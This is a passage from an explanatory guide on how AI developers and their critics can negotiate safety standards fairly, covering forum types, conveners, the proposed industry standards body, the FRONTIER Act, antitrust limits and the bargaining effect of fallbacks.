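# How to structure consultation between AI developers and their critics when safety standards are negotiated

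## What a negotiated AI safety standard is and what a fair hearing requires

A safety standard is a written set of requirements for building, testing or running something so that it does less harm. There are safety standards for electrical plugs, ladders and aircraft parts. A standard for artificial intelligence (AI) might list the dangerous capabilities a company must test a model for before release, or set a deadline for reporting accidents. A standard is negotiated when parties with different interests agree on the text among themselves, whether or not it later becomes legally binding.

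Developers and external critics do most of the arguing over a safety standard. Developers are the companies that build AI models and would have to follow the standard (EU texts call them "providers"). External critics are people and organisations outside the developers who contest the developers' practice or the draft standard, such as civil society groups, academics and former employees. One critic may find a draft too weak, another may find it too strong, and a third may think it regulates the wrong thing.

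### Standards, company policies and laws

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognised body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, according to HL7 UK, which works on health care data standards.

A negotiated AI safety standard commits every company that adopts it to the same rules, and none of them can rewrite it alone. Suppose a draft standard contained the clause "no release until an outside evaluator has had 20 working days' access to the model". A developer could put the same sentence into its own safety policy, but it could also remove it a week later, or decide by itself that a consultant on its payroll counts as "outside". The difference matters because developers do much of their own safety testing, which, as Business Standard's *US AI accord*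 observed, can leave a company as both the creator and the main assessor of its technology. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued that AI companies already have internal safety systems but need independent standard-setting and auditing.

A law differs from both because a regulator can enforce it against a company that never agreed to it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) classes statutes and government regulations as hard law. It classes standards, certifications, codes of conduct and principles as soft law, which companies, non-profits and standards organisations tend to write. On its own, soft law applies only to those who adopt it.

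That changes once a law points to the standard. The EU's AI Act sets broad duties and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. A code of practice, which companies may sign to show how they meet a legal duty, carries somewhat less weight. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the EU code has effects similar to a presumption of compliance, although only harmonised standards can formally provide one. Article 56 of the Act also allows the EU authorities to approve a code and give it general validity throughout the Union.

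Trade law also gives standards force. A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement obliges governments to use international standards as a basis for regulation, with some freedom over which standard they choose and how they use it (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013, *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement*). ISO therefore asks people who review its drafts to consider whether a draft could become a standard that national regulations refer to, as in the cover notice on ISO/IEC's *Recommended practices for standardization by national bodies of ISO and IEC* (2018).

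A government can also make meeting a standard a condition of entering a market. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed that developers voluntarily share their most advanced models with a new standards body up to 30 days before release. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, he wanted passing the body's tests to become a requirement for deployment in the United States once the tests had proved effective. The invented 20-day clause is close to what people in the industry have suggested, and a clause of this kind could start as voluntary and later become a requirement for release.

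Anyone who negotiates a "voluntary" text should therefore read it as a possible draft of the law. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that industry involvement in standard-setting, combined with the discretion the AI Act leaves to developers, could weaken the limits on AI agents, which are systems that act with little human supervision. If they are right, a concession made in drafting the standard also weakens the legal duty, and few legislators will notice.

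### Four kinds of forum

Every negotiation needs a convener, the body that calls the forum, sets its mandate and appoints its chairs. Four kinds of forum now produce AI safety standards or something close to them.

In a formal standards committee, a standards organisation drafts the text under permanent, published procedures. The European organisations CEN and CENELEC do this for the AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. For a regulator's code of practice, a public authority brings companies and others together to turn legal duties into concrete measures. The leading case is the EU's code for general-purpose AI models. In a company-founded body, developers create an organisation to write rules for their own industry. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*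 (Stan, 2026) compares it to the body through which American brokers police themselves. A government-company accord is a text that political leaders and executives sign directly, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes that accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

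### What developers and critics need from each other

Developers hold most of the evidence. They know how their models behaved in unpublished tests and how long an evaluation takes. For the 20-day clause, they are best placed to say whether an evaluator can work on the model without putting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) at risk of theft. Developers also have to carry out whatever the forum adopts, and a clause can't protect anyone if engineers can't apply it. CSIS, commenting on the first draft of the EU code in November 2024, thought officials would probably take the developers' feedback very seriously for this reason.

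The same position gives developers a motive to understate what is possible. A company that profits from an early release is poorly placed to decide alone how much testing is enough. Critics can judge without that motive, and some of them speak for people who would bear the harm but have no say in the company.

A former employee may have both inside knowledge and distance from the company. David Robinson had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team when the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) quoted him. He said that letting the companies police themselves was "no substitute for hard law" and that the time between model generations was now "measured in weeks". Both sides can use the second remark when they argue over the invented clause. Its twenty working days are four weeks, so a developer can object that the wait takes up most of a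 product cycle. A critic can answer that without the wait, no outsider would finish examining a model before its successor arrived.

Independence is a matter of degree, though. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, paid for the report by Faveri and colleagues. Gardhouse and colleagues, who are much more worried about industry influence, acknowledge support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, which both fund work on AI risk. This funding doesn't refute either paper, but a forum that asks developers to declare their interests should ask critics to do the same. It should also scrutinize a group's claim to speak for the public as closely as a company's claim about costs.

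CSIS also predicted what each side would say about the EU code. Civil society groups and independent experts would press for stricter measures, more public transparency and fewer allowances for proportionality, while developers would call many measures burdensome or unfeasible and say that transparency endangered trade secrets. Neither side knows enough to settle these claims alone. Developers hold the facts that determine whether a measure is feasible, and someone else has to check those facts.

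A challenged party is anyone whose conduct, interest or position is called into question by a draft or an objection. This can be a critic as well as a developer. The 20-day clause challenges developers, but if a developer produced records showing that outside evaluators found every serious fault within five days, the critic who asked for 20 would become the challenged party. That critic would then need access to the records and time to answer them.

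Developers can also be excluded from negotiations. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, relays the fear that the planned company-founded body could become a barrier to entry, and that some competitors, especially developers of open models, might struggle to take part in writing its standards. Procedures that protect only people labeled critics would not help these developers.

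### Being admitted, being heard, being weighed and getting one's way

People who complain about unfair consultation often confuse four things. A party is admitted if it receives the drafts and has a way to respond to them, either through a seat or through a right to send written comments. It is heard if the people who decide understand its objection while they can still change the text. They weigh the objection if they examine the evidence for it, compare that with the evidence against it and reply with reasons. The party gets its way if they change the text as it asked.

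A forum can admit critics without hearing them, or hear them without weighing their objections. In a meeting with hundreds of participants, very few may get a hearing. A secretariat that reads every comment and replies "noted" has heard the objectors but has not weighed their objections.

A forum can owe every party admission, a hearing and a weighing of its views, but it cannot owe every party a result it likes. If one party wants a wait of five days and another wants 40, no text will satisfy both. A convener who promises to satisfy everyone in effect promises a veto to whoever holds out longest. This often favours a developer, which can keep releasing models during the talks, though much depends on the fallback, the terms that take effect if the parties do not agree. Admission, hearing and weighing do not create this conflict. Hearing the developer takes nothing from the critic except time,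 and the forum can save time by grouping objections that make the same point.

A critic may reply that a hearing is easy to grant, and that consultation lends respectability to a text the developers would have written anyway. This criticism is sound when the forum keeps no record of how it weighed the arguments, because nobody can then tell whether it rejected an argument or ignored it. One remedy is an objection log, which records every objection with its evidence, the answer given and the resulting change to the text. The answer should be a disposition, the forum's recorded decision on the objection, with reasons. The party that wanted 40 days may still lose, but it can see why, and it can show others if the reason is bad.

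Conveners need a separate check on who is admitted. They often group participants with a similar stake into interest categories so they can count and limit each category's seats or votes. A forum has balance if no category has the numbers to carry or block decisions by itself. Dominance is control of the outcome by one interest, through numbers, resources or position, to the exclusion of other views. A balanced forum can still be dominated, because equal votes give a side little influence if only its opponents have the test results or can afford to send people to every meeting.

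### Consensus and the WTO principles

Formal standards organisations have long made a similar separation. ISO/IEC (2026), the joint rulebook of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, defines consensus as "general agreement" without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from "any important part of the concerned interests". The process must also seek to take all parties' views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus need not imply unanimity. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, takes the same wording from a 2004 guide.

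Opposition counts as sustained only if the objectors have voiced it at a minuted meeting and maintained it. Complaints made in the press or in informal conversation are not enough. Those who sustain an objection "have a right to be heard", and the committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve it. The leaders need not succeed, and the objectors have no veto. Committees must also respond to all comments they receive.

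The definition's weak point is how much it leaves to those leaders, who decide case by case which interests are "concerned" and alone judge whether consensus exists. Suppose one small developer opposes the 20-day clause. If the chair treats all AI companies as a single interest, he or she may record the opposition and carry on, but if small developers count as a separate interest, the committee could have to look for a compromise.

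The second yardstick is a set of six principles for developing international standards, which a WTO committee adopted in November 2000. WTO (2017) reprints them in full. The table summarizes each principle and what it might mean for the invented clause.

| Principle | What the WTO text asks for | Applied to the 20-day clause |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Early notice, access to drafts, and adequate time for written comments that the body then takes into account | Outsiders learn of the plan while the number of days is still open |
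| Openness | Participation without discrimination at every stage, from the first proposal to adoption | Critics and small developers can question whether a waiting period is the right tool at all |
| Impartiality and consensus | No privilege for particular suppliers, countries or regions, and an effort to reconcile conflicting arguments | The wait does not simply match one company's release calendar |
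| Effectiveness and relevance | Attention to regulatory needs, markets and science; requirements based on performance where possible | The forum considers requiring a completed set of tests instead of a number of days |
| Coherence | No overlap or conflict with the work of other international bodies | One evaluation can serve several standards |
| Development dimension | Practical help for developing countries to take part | Experts from poorer countries receive support to join the drafting |

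These principles suit AI forums partly because they concern how a body works rather than who founded it. Weiss (2016) reads the decision to mean that a standard is truly international because of the process used to develop it, not the name of the body. A body founded by companies could in principle pass this test. ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010) is more guarded about such bodies. It accepts that private standards may be valid for their purpose, but says that they do not follow the disciplines of formal international ones. Both sources have an interest in the matter, since Weiss wrote for ASTM, an American standards organisation that competes with ISO, and ISO was defending its own standards.

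The WTO committee wrote its six principles for trade between countries, so they guard against favouritism towards a supplier or a region but do not address the gap between a wealthy company and a civil society group in the same city. A forum could satisfy all six and leave that gap untouched, a limit that matters more for AI. The sixth principle comes closest to addressing it, by warning against the "de facto" exclusion of developing countries from a process that is open to them on paper but that they cannot afford to use. The same reasoning applies to a critic with two employees and no travel budget.

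## Choosing who convenes the talks and with what mandate

Someone must first decide whether to negotiate the standard at all. An authority can instead write the text itself, publish it and invite written comments. This already lets critics take part, and their views get a hearing if officials read the comments carefully. Negotiation takes much longer, requiring months of meetings among people who disagree, some of whom can spare the time far more easily than others. It is worthwhile only if the parties can produce something together that officials could not write alone, such as a testing period that engineers can work with and critics trust.

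### When negotiation is worth trying

US federal agencies normally make regulations by publishing a draft, taking public comments and issuing a final rule, a procedure called notice-and-comment rulemaking. The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 lets an agency first have a committee of affected parties and agency staff negotiate the draft. The agency then publishes it for comment as usual.

Under the Act, the head of the agency must first consider whether there is a need for the rule, whether talks would delay it unreasonably, and several further questions:

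- Will the rule significantly affect a limited number of identifiable interests?
- Can a committee represent those interests in a balanced way, through people who can speak for them and will negotiate in good faith?
- Is the committee reasonably likely to reach consensus within a fixed period?
- Does the agency have the staff and money to support the talks, and will it base its proposal on the committee's consensus as far as the law allows?

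For the invented 20-day clause, large developers, small developers, evaluators and safety groups are easy to identify, but the people a dangerous model might harm are not, since they could be anyone. A committee can seat groups that claim to speak for those people, but that claim is much harder to check than a trade association's claim to speak for its members.

Whether the parties can negotiate in good faith depends on what they disagree about. If a developer thinks a 20-day wait is too long and a critic thinks it is too short, they can trade, for example by agreeing to a shorter wait in return for fuller access. A critic who believes that nobody should build the model has nothing to trade, and neither does a developer who rejects all outside testing. A convener who sends that kind of dispute to a drafting committee will probably get a deadlock or a text that avoids the subject.

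The 1990 Act, unlike ISO and the IEC, defines consensus as unanimous agreement among the interests represented, unless the committee agrees on another definition. One interest can therefore block the draft, so the agency has to judge beforehand whether any of them is likely to do so.

### Interviewing the parties before the first meeting

An agency can hire a neutral outsider to help it answer these questions. (The Act calls this person a "convener", but here the word means the body that calls the forum.) The outsider identifies the people the rule would significantly affect, talks to them about their concerns, and reports on whether a committee is feasible. Anyone may ask to see the report.

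In private interviews, the parties can say things they would not say in front of each other. A developer might admit that it could accept a 15-day wait if its competitors had to wait too. A safety group might care less about the number of days than about who picks the evaluator. The neutral can ask each party who has authority to commit it, what evidence would change its mind, and what it would do if the talks collapsed. The answers may show that the talks would fail, and it is much better to learn this from two dozen interviews than from a year of meetings.

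The agency then has to publish its plan for the committee, listing the interests it has identified and the people it proposes to represent them. Anyone who thinks the list leaves out their interest has at least 30 days to comment or apply for a seat. An AI forum could easily copy this step. It would help small developers in particular, because a convener who talks mainly to the largest companies may not notice that small ones have different problems.

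The interviews also inform the mandate, the written instruction that fixes what the forum may decide. For the invented clause, it should state whether participants may reject a waiting period altogether or only argue about its length. A critic who learns in the third month that the waiting period itself was never open to debate has good reason to feel cheated. The mandate should also name the body that adopts the final text, state how far that body has promised to follow what the forum agrees, and set an end date, a budget and a fallback.

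### What American experience shows

In *Assessing Consensus* (1997), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese tested whether negotiated rulemaking produces quicker rules and fewer lawsuits, as its supporters had promised. They reasoned that people who had agreed on a text would have little reason to sue over it. Coglianese found 35 negotiated rules that federal agencies had completed by the end of 1996, and looked most closely at the twelve from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Those took 2.8 years on average, compared with 3.0 years for EPA rules in general. Six of the twelve (50%) were challenged in court, compared with about 26% of all the agency's significant rules. Coglianese argued that negotiation creates its own disputes, over who belongs on the committee and whether the agency has kept to the deal.

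Philip Harter, a lawyer and mediator who had done much to develop the method, replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000) that Coglianese had measured the time badly and had included cases in which the committee never reached agreement or the agency did not follow it. By Harter's count, successful negotiations took roughly a third less time than ordinary rulemaking. He also thought it misleading to treat all lawsuits alike, since some concerned side issues and others settled before any judge ruled on the merits. Coglianese answered in 2001 that Harter, by leaving out the failures, had measured only the method's successes.

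Harter's calculation estimates what a committee gains if it agrees. A convener deciding whether to start can't know that the committee will agree, and so needs the average that includes the failures. Both calculations are weak evidence, because twelve rules is a small sample and the EPA did not choose them at random. It may have picked easy subjects, which would make negotiation look better than it is, or unusually contentious ones, which would make it look worse.

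Surveys of participants are more favourable to negotiation. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin, in *Regulatory Negotiation versus Conventional Rule Making* (2000), compared the views of 101 participants in eight negotiated EPA rules with those of 51 participants in six conventional ones. The negotiators reported learning more, thought better of the resulting rules and were more satisfied overall. Jody Freeman and Langbein used the same surveys to argue, in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (2000), that negotiation makes a rule more acceptable to the people who help develop it.

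These are the opinions of participants, though, who may come to like a text after spending months on it. Coglianese made the broader point in *Is Satisfaction Success?* (2003) that satisfied participants can still write a poor rule. In an AI forum, developers and a few critics might be satisfied with a clause that does little for anyone who wasn't in the talks.

On balance, the studies support negotiation as a way to gather information and gain acceptance, but they give a convener little reason to expect it to be fast. If a danger is urgent, an authority would do better to issue a provisional rule first and then negotiate its replacement.

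### The body that three developers are planning

Who convenes the talks affects what kind of agreement is possible. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would make the companies themselves the conveners.

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Only part of the plan is public. The idea came from Hassabis's July proposal, which was modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body that oversees American brokerage firms. Hassabis wrote that the funding would "likely mostly come from industry" because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and computing power.

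Nearly everything else comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. Its *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dated the start of the talks to before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and audits. Later that month, the site's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a body without government oversight that the companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan relayed that account but noted that The Next Web had not verified it and that nobody had specified the body's enforcement powers. No reliable report since September has added to this account.

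On this account, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, define how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and set qualifications for auditors. Its planners disagree about whether it should also test models itself, alongside the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* relayed that some planners think CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. They may be right, but they also have an interest in who does the testing.

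The scope is unsettled too. According to 李, the planners do not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, but the authority would decide which models reach the threshold and could bring these companies in later. They should therefore have a place in the talks from the start.

The companies had originally wanted federal oversight. According to 李, the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, and officials then told the three companies to find agreement within the industry first. If so, the authority lost its public half for political reasons, and the planners kept the FINRA model without the government oversight that most distinguishes FINRA from a trade association.

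### What FINRA has that the planned authority would lack

FINRA is a private organisation funded by brokerage firms, but it can't normally change its rules alone. US securities law requires it to file each proposed change with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets. The filing must explain the purpose of the change and its effect on competition. The SEC publishes the filing and takes comments from anyone, usually for 21 days.

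The SEC then has 45 days from publication, extendable to 90, to approve the change, reject it or open proceedings on whether to reject it. It may approve only if the change is consistent with the securities laws, which require FINRA's rules to protect investors and the public interest and to avoid unnecessary burdens on competition. Some routine changes take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend those within 60 days. It can also amend or delete FINRA's existing rules on its own initiative.

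| Question | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who must follow the rules? | Nearly every firm that trades securities with the American public, because the law makes it join | Unsettled; no law would make a developer join |
| Who reviews a new rule? | The SEC, after public comment | No government agency |
| Who can overrule the body? | The SEC and the federal courts | No public authority with a specific power to do so |
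| Where can a member appeal a penalty? | To the SEC, then to a federal court | Unknown |

Suppose such an authority adopted a five-day wait when critics had asked for 20 days. Under an arrangement like FINRA's, the critics could give their evidence to an agency that can reject the rule and must decide by a legal standard and give reasons. The authority would have to defend its rule to that agency. Without that review, the critics could complain only to the authority itself or to the press.

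SEC review is a limited check on FINRA. The SEC seldom rejects FINRA's filings outright, and the firms that comment on them usually know far more about the subject than members of the public do. But the prospect of review affects what FINRA proposes.

Government oversight also protects the regulated companies. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that a brokerage firm was likely to succeed in arguing that FINRA could not expel it before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private body that can shut a company out of its market has something close to public power, and the court wanted a public official to make the final decision. If developers had to pass the planned authority's tests before release, as Hassabis hopes, a small developer that failed them would have a similar complaint.

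A body without such an agency could imitate parts of the arrangement by publishing its drafts, promising written answers and appointing outsiders to review its rules. But the founding companies could later withdraw any of these commitments, most likely when a review first went against them.

### Governments as conveners

A government can convene talks without providing the kind of oversight the SEC gives FINRA. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an agreement between President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Trump called it "morally binding", according to WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord left open whether to turn its steps into law "over time". No critics signed it, and there was no public comment period before the signing.

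Officials and companies met again on 3 December 2026 to set deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported from a White House statement. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

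These dates are more concrete than most voluntary promises, and outsiders can see whether the companies meet them. But the deadline for hiring the auditor oddly falls a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor would presumably check. The standards are also internal, so there could be six quite different sets of rules, and a critic who found one of them weak would have to take that up with the company concerned.

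A voluntary accord may not outlast the administration that arranged it. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that, after the 2024 election, journalists asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their pledges, and only some explicitly said they would. The others had not necessarily abandoned theirs, but nobody could require them to answer.

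A convener can also have prestige but no formal power. In December 2026 King Charles III gathered executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles for AI. One principle is that developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles are not meant to shape a future regulatory system. Such a convener can bring rivals together and perhaps get them to agree on language, but someone else would have to turn "proportionate responsibility" into a rule that an auditor can check.

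The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would give the task to a public agency. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill was introduced and referred to two committees on 23 July 2026. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would use notice-and-comment rulemaking to set minimum requirements for large developers' safety frameworks. Critics and developers would have the same legal right to comment, and neither would need an invitation from the other.

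The bill would create two kinds of outside check, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out in detail:

- **A yearly compliance audit.** This applies to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor examines whether the company has followed its own framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.
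- **An ongoing assessment of whether the safeguards are good enough.** This applies above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. A government-licensed verifier reports at least every six months, and sends the report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

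A company could pass the compliance audit with a weak framework, as long as it followed it. The second check addresses that but leaves much of the standard's content to the verifiers. Each applicant for a licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate. The bill's list of licensing procedures includes expert panels to advise on licences, but not public comment on an applicant's plan. Critics could comment on the general regulations and still have no say over the test for whether a particular safeguard is enough.

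Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted this model of verification, argues that the arrangement avoids writing one testing method into law, lets competing verifiers improve their methods, and allows the government to revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails in practice. This argument has some force because models change quickly. But developers hire the verifiers, so they may choose whichever one is easiest to satisfy. The bill's independence rules should reduce that risk, though it will be hard to know by how much until some verifiers have refused to approve a large client.

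The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue the main regulations. The EPA's negotiated rules took close to three years, so a full negotiating committee would be unrealistic. Short interviews and written comments would fit the deadline better, and the agency could negotiate selected parts of the regulations at its yearly review.

The bill is also still changing. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version under which more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but the full text was not yet public at the end of that month. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and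 its sponsors would have to reintroduce it under Democratic majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described those majorities as eager to investigate technology companies.

California's recommendations of 18 November 2026 would also have the state set the baseline. Developers could still help draft the standards, for example by advising on how to run a test or protect model weights, but they could not negotiate requirements below that baseline.

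Any forum's mandate depends partly on how much room states have to regulate AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate on the subject in December. Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, wanted one national approach and warned that inconsistent rules fall hardest on small businesses. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thought Congress should match the strongest state protections. A minimum set by state law gives critics something to fall back on in a national negotiation, and if federal law removes it, they depend much more on what they can win in the forum.

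### The case for and against letting companies lead

Companies can move quickly. The six signatories of the White House accord had a list of deadlines about two months after signing, while the FRONTIER Act was still in draft more than four months after its introduction. Developers also bring expertise, can pay for the computers needed for large-scale testing, and may be less resistant to a standard they helped write.

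A quick promise is less impressive if the company already intended to do what it promised, and the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by WSVN, that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form. Developers can also contribute their expertise through witnesses, secondees and technical working groups to a forum that someone else convenes and runs.

Many critics reject company leadership outright. A coalition letter to the US Senate (hosted by ARI, 2026) called on Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards. Signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute. In October, about 400 scientists went further, arguing that voluntary commitments are not enough and asking for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reports (Report, *Scientists call for international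 body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026).

Some developers are suspicious too. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted the need for guardrails but said the real dispute was about who drafts them, who is allowed to take part and who benefits from the result. Cohere competes with those laboratories, so it has its own reasons to object. While the safety groups fear that the companies will write weak rules, Cohere fears rules that its larger rivals can easily afford. A standard that combined a lenient test with expensive paperwork could realize both fears.

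Not all AI companies insist on self-regulation. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It would probably be better for companies to propose technical methods and for a public body to choose among them after hearing objections. If no public body is willing to do this, a company-led forum is still more useful than none, provided that it publishes its drafts and outsiders have the authority to reject them.

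### Antitrust limits on talks among competitors

The charge of forming a cartel can also be a legal one, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually judge safety standards by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement on how to measure a dangerous capability would rarely cause legal trouble, but one on prices, customers or output is far riskier.

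The hypothetical 20-day clause is uncomfortably close to that line. Developers can document a safety purpose for the wait if they agree that an evaluator must have time to finish certain tests, but they are restricting supply if they use the same meeting to settle when each will launch its next model. Saying that an agreement concerns safety is not a defence in itself. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

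Cooperation among companies can also slow safety improvements. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the major American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay introducing them. The companies settled without a trial. A developer that is close to a better safeguard might likewise face pressure from other developers to hold it back until they can match it.

A standards body can be liable for the actions of its officials. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held an engineering society responsible for a misleading interpretation of its boiler code, although the society's leadership had not approved the interpretation. Officials of the society had helped issue it, and it made a company's safety device look unsafe. One of those officials worked for a competitor that gained from it.

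Government involvement protects competitors only if it has a legal basis. Competitors may jointly lobby for a regulation, and courts have in some cases exempted conduct that the SEC actively supervises. An official's informal encouragement gives no such protection, so if the White House did tell the three developers to find agreement among themselves, that would not excuse an otherwise unlawful deal. Because the planned authority has no agency above it, its founders are therefore more exposed, as well as its critics.

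A 2004 US statute limits the antitrust liability of standards organisations. If they notify the antitrust authorities, they face actual damages instead of the usual triple damages, and courts must weigh the benefits of their standards work. To qualify, an organisation's procedures must include openness, a balance of interests, due process and an appeal. These protections don't cover the companies that take part, or exchanges of information about prices and sales that the standard doesn't require. EU competition guidelines also treat standards favourably when participation is unrestricted, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary and access is on fair terms.

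A convener should have a competition lawyer approve each agenda and attend the meetings. Companies can send sensitive figures, such as the length and cost of their evaluations, to a neutral third party who shares only the combined results with the forum. Participants should not discuss release dates or prices. The convener should also be wary of antitrust law being used as an excuse for secrecy. Although the law gives developers a reason to keep commercial plans from one another, it gives them very little reason to keep a draft safety standard from their critics.

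## Setting what happens if no agreement is reached

If a forum's mandate sets no fallback for failed negotiations, existing arrangements continue, which for AI usually means that developers follow their own policies. Anyone content with that can get what they want by never agreeing, however fair the meetings are.

### The arithmetic of refusing

Suppose the hypothetical 20-day clause would cost a developer 10 units in lost sales and staff time. If the talks fail, the legislature may pass a binding rule that would cost the developer 30 units. A developer that puts the chance of this at 40% expects refusal to cost 0.4 × 30 = 12 units, so agreeing is less costly. At 20%, the expected cost of refusal is only 6 units, so stalling is less costly. The two options cost the same when the chance is one in three.

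The fallback also affects the terms. If each day of waiting reduces the developer's payoff by half a unit, then it would accept up to 12 days at 20% and up to 24 at 40%. At 20%, the developer could still offer only 12 days even if critics had excellent evidence that evaluators need 20.

Delay itself benefits a developer, because the clause does not apply while talks continue. The developer may therefore prefer an expected cost of 12 that starts in three years to a cost of 10 that starts now.

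Critics can stall for the same reason. Suppose each day of waiting is worth half a unit to them and the strict law is worth 30. If they think the law has a 40% chance of passing, they expect 12 units from a breakdown in talks and only 10 from the 20-day clause, so they do better by holding out. If they think the chance is 20%, they expect only 6 units from a breakdown and do better by accepting the clause.

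A deal therefore depends on what each side believes about the law:

| Developer's estimate of the chance of a strict law | Critics' estimate | Waits that both would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 12 to 24 days |
| 40% | 40% | 24 days only |
| 20% | 40% | None: the developer stops at 12 and the critics start at 24 |

In the last row, both sides are optimistic about what will happen without an agreement, and even a skilled chair will not get them to agree while both remain optimistic. A convener can sometimes bring their expectations closer together by giving everyone the same independent briefing on the prospects for legislation.

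This crude model leaves out bad publicity and any dislike of uncertainty, and it assumes that each day benefits critics as much as it hurts the developer. If fuller access to the AI model would benefit critics more than it would hurt the developer, the two sides can trade access for days, which makes agreement possible in more cases.

### Do Not Track, 2011 to 2019

Companies whose adverts and scripts appear on many websites can build a history of the pages a person visits. Do Not Track was a browser setting that let people object to this by sending a short signal, "DNT: 1", with each page request. In September 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, formed a working group to standardise Do Not Track, whose members included browser makers, advertisers and privacy advocates.

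Browsers could easily send the signal, but the members could not agree on what a company had to do when it received one. The Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of advertising trade groups, proposed that companies stop keeping the addresses of the pages a person had visited. Under this proposal, according to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013), companies could still have collected general information about the person's presumed interests, such as travel. Privacy advocates wanted tighter limits on collection itself. The members also disagreed about which default settings a browser could use, and whether websites could ignore signals from a browser that broke the rules.

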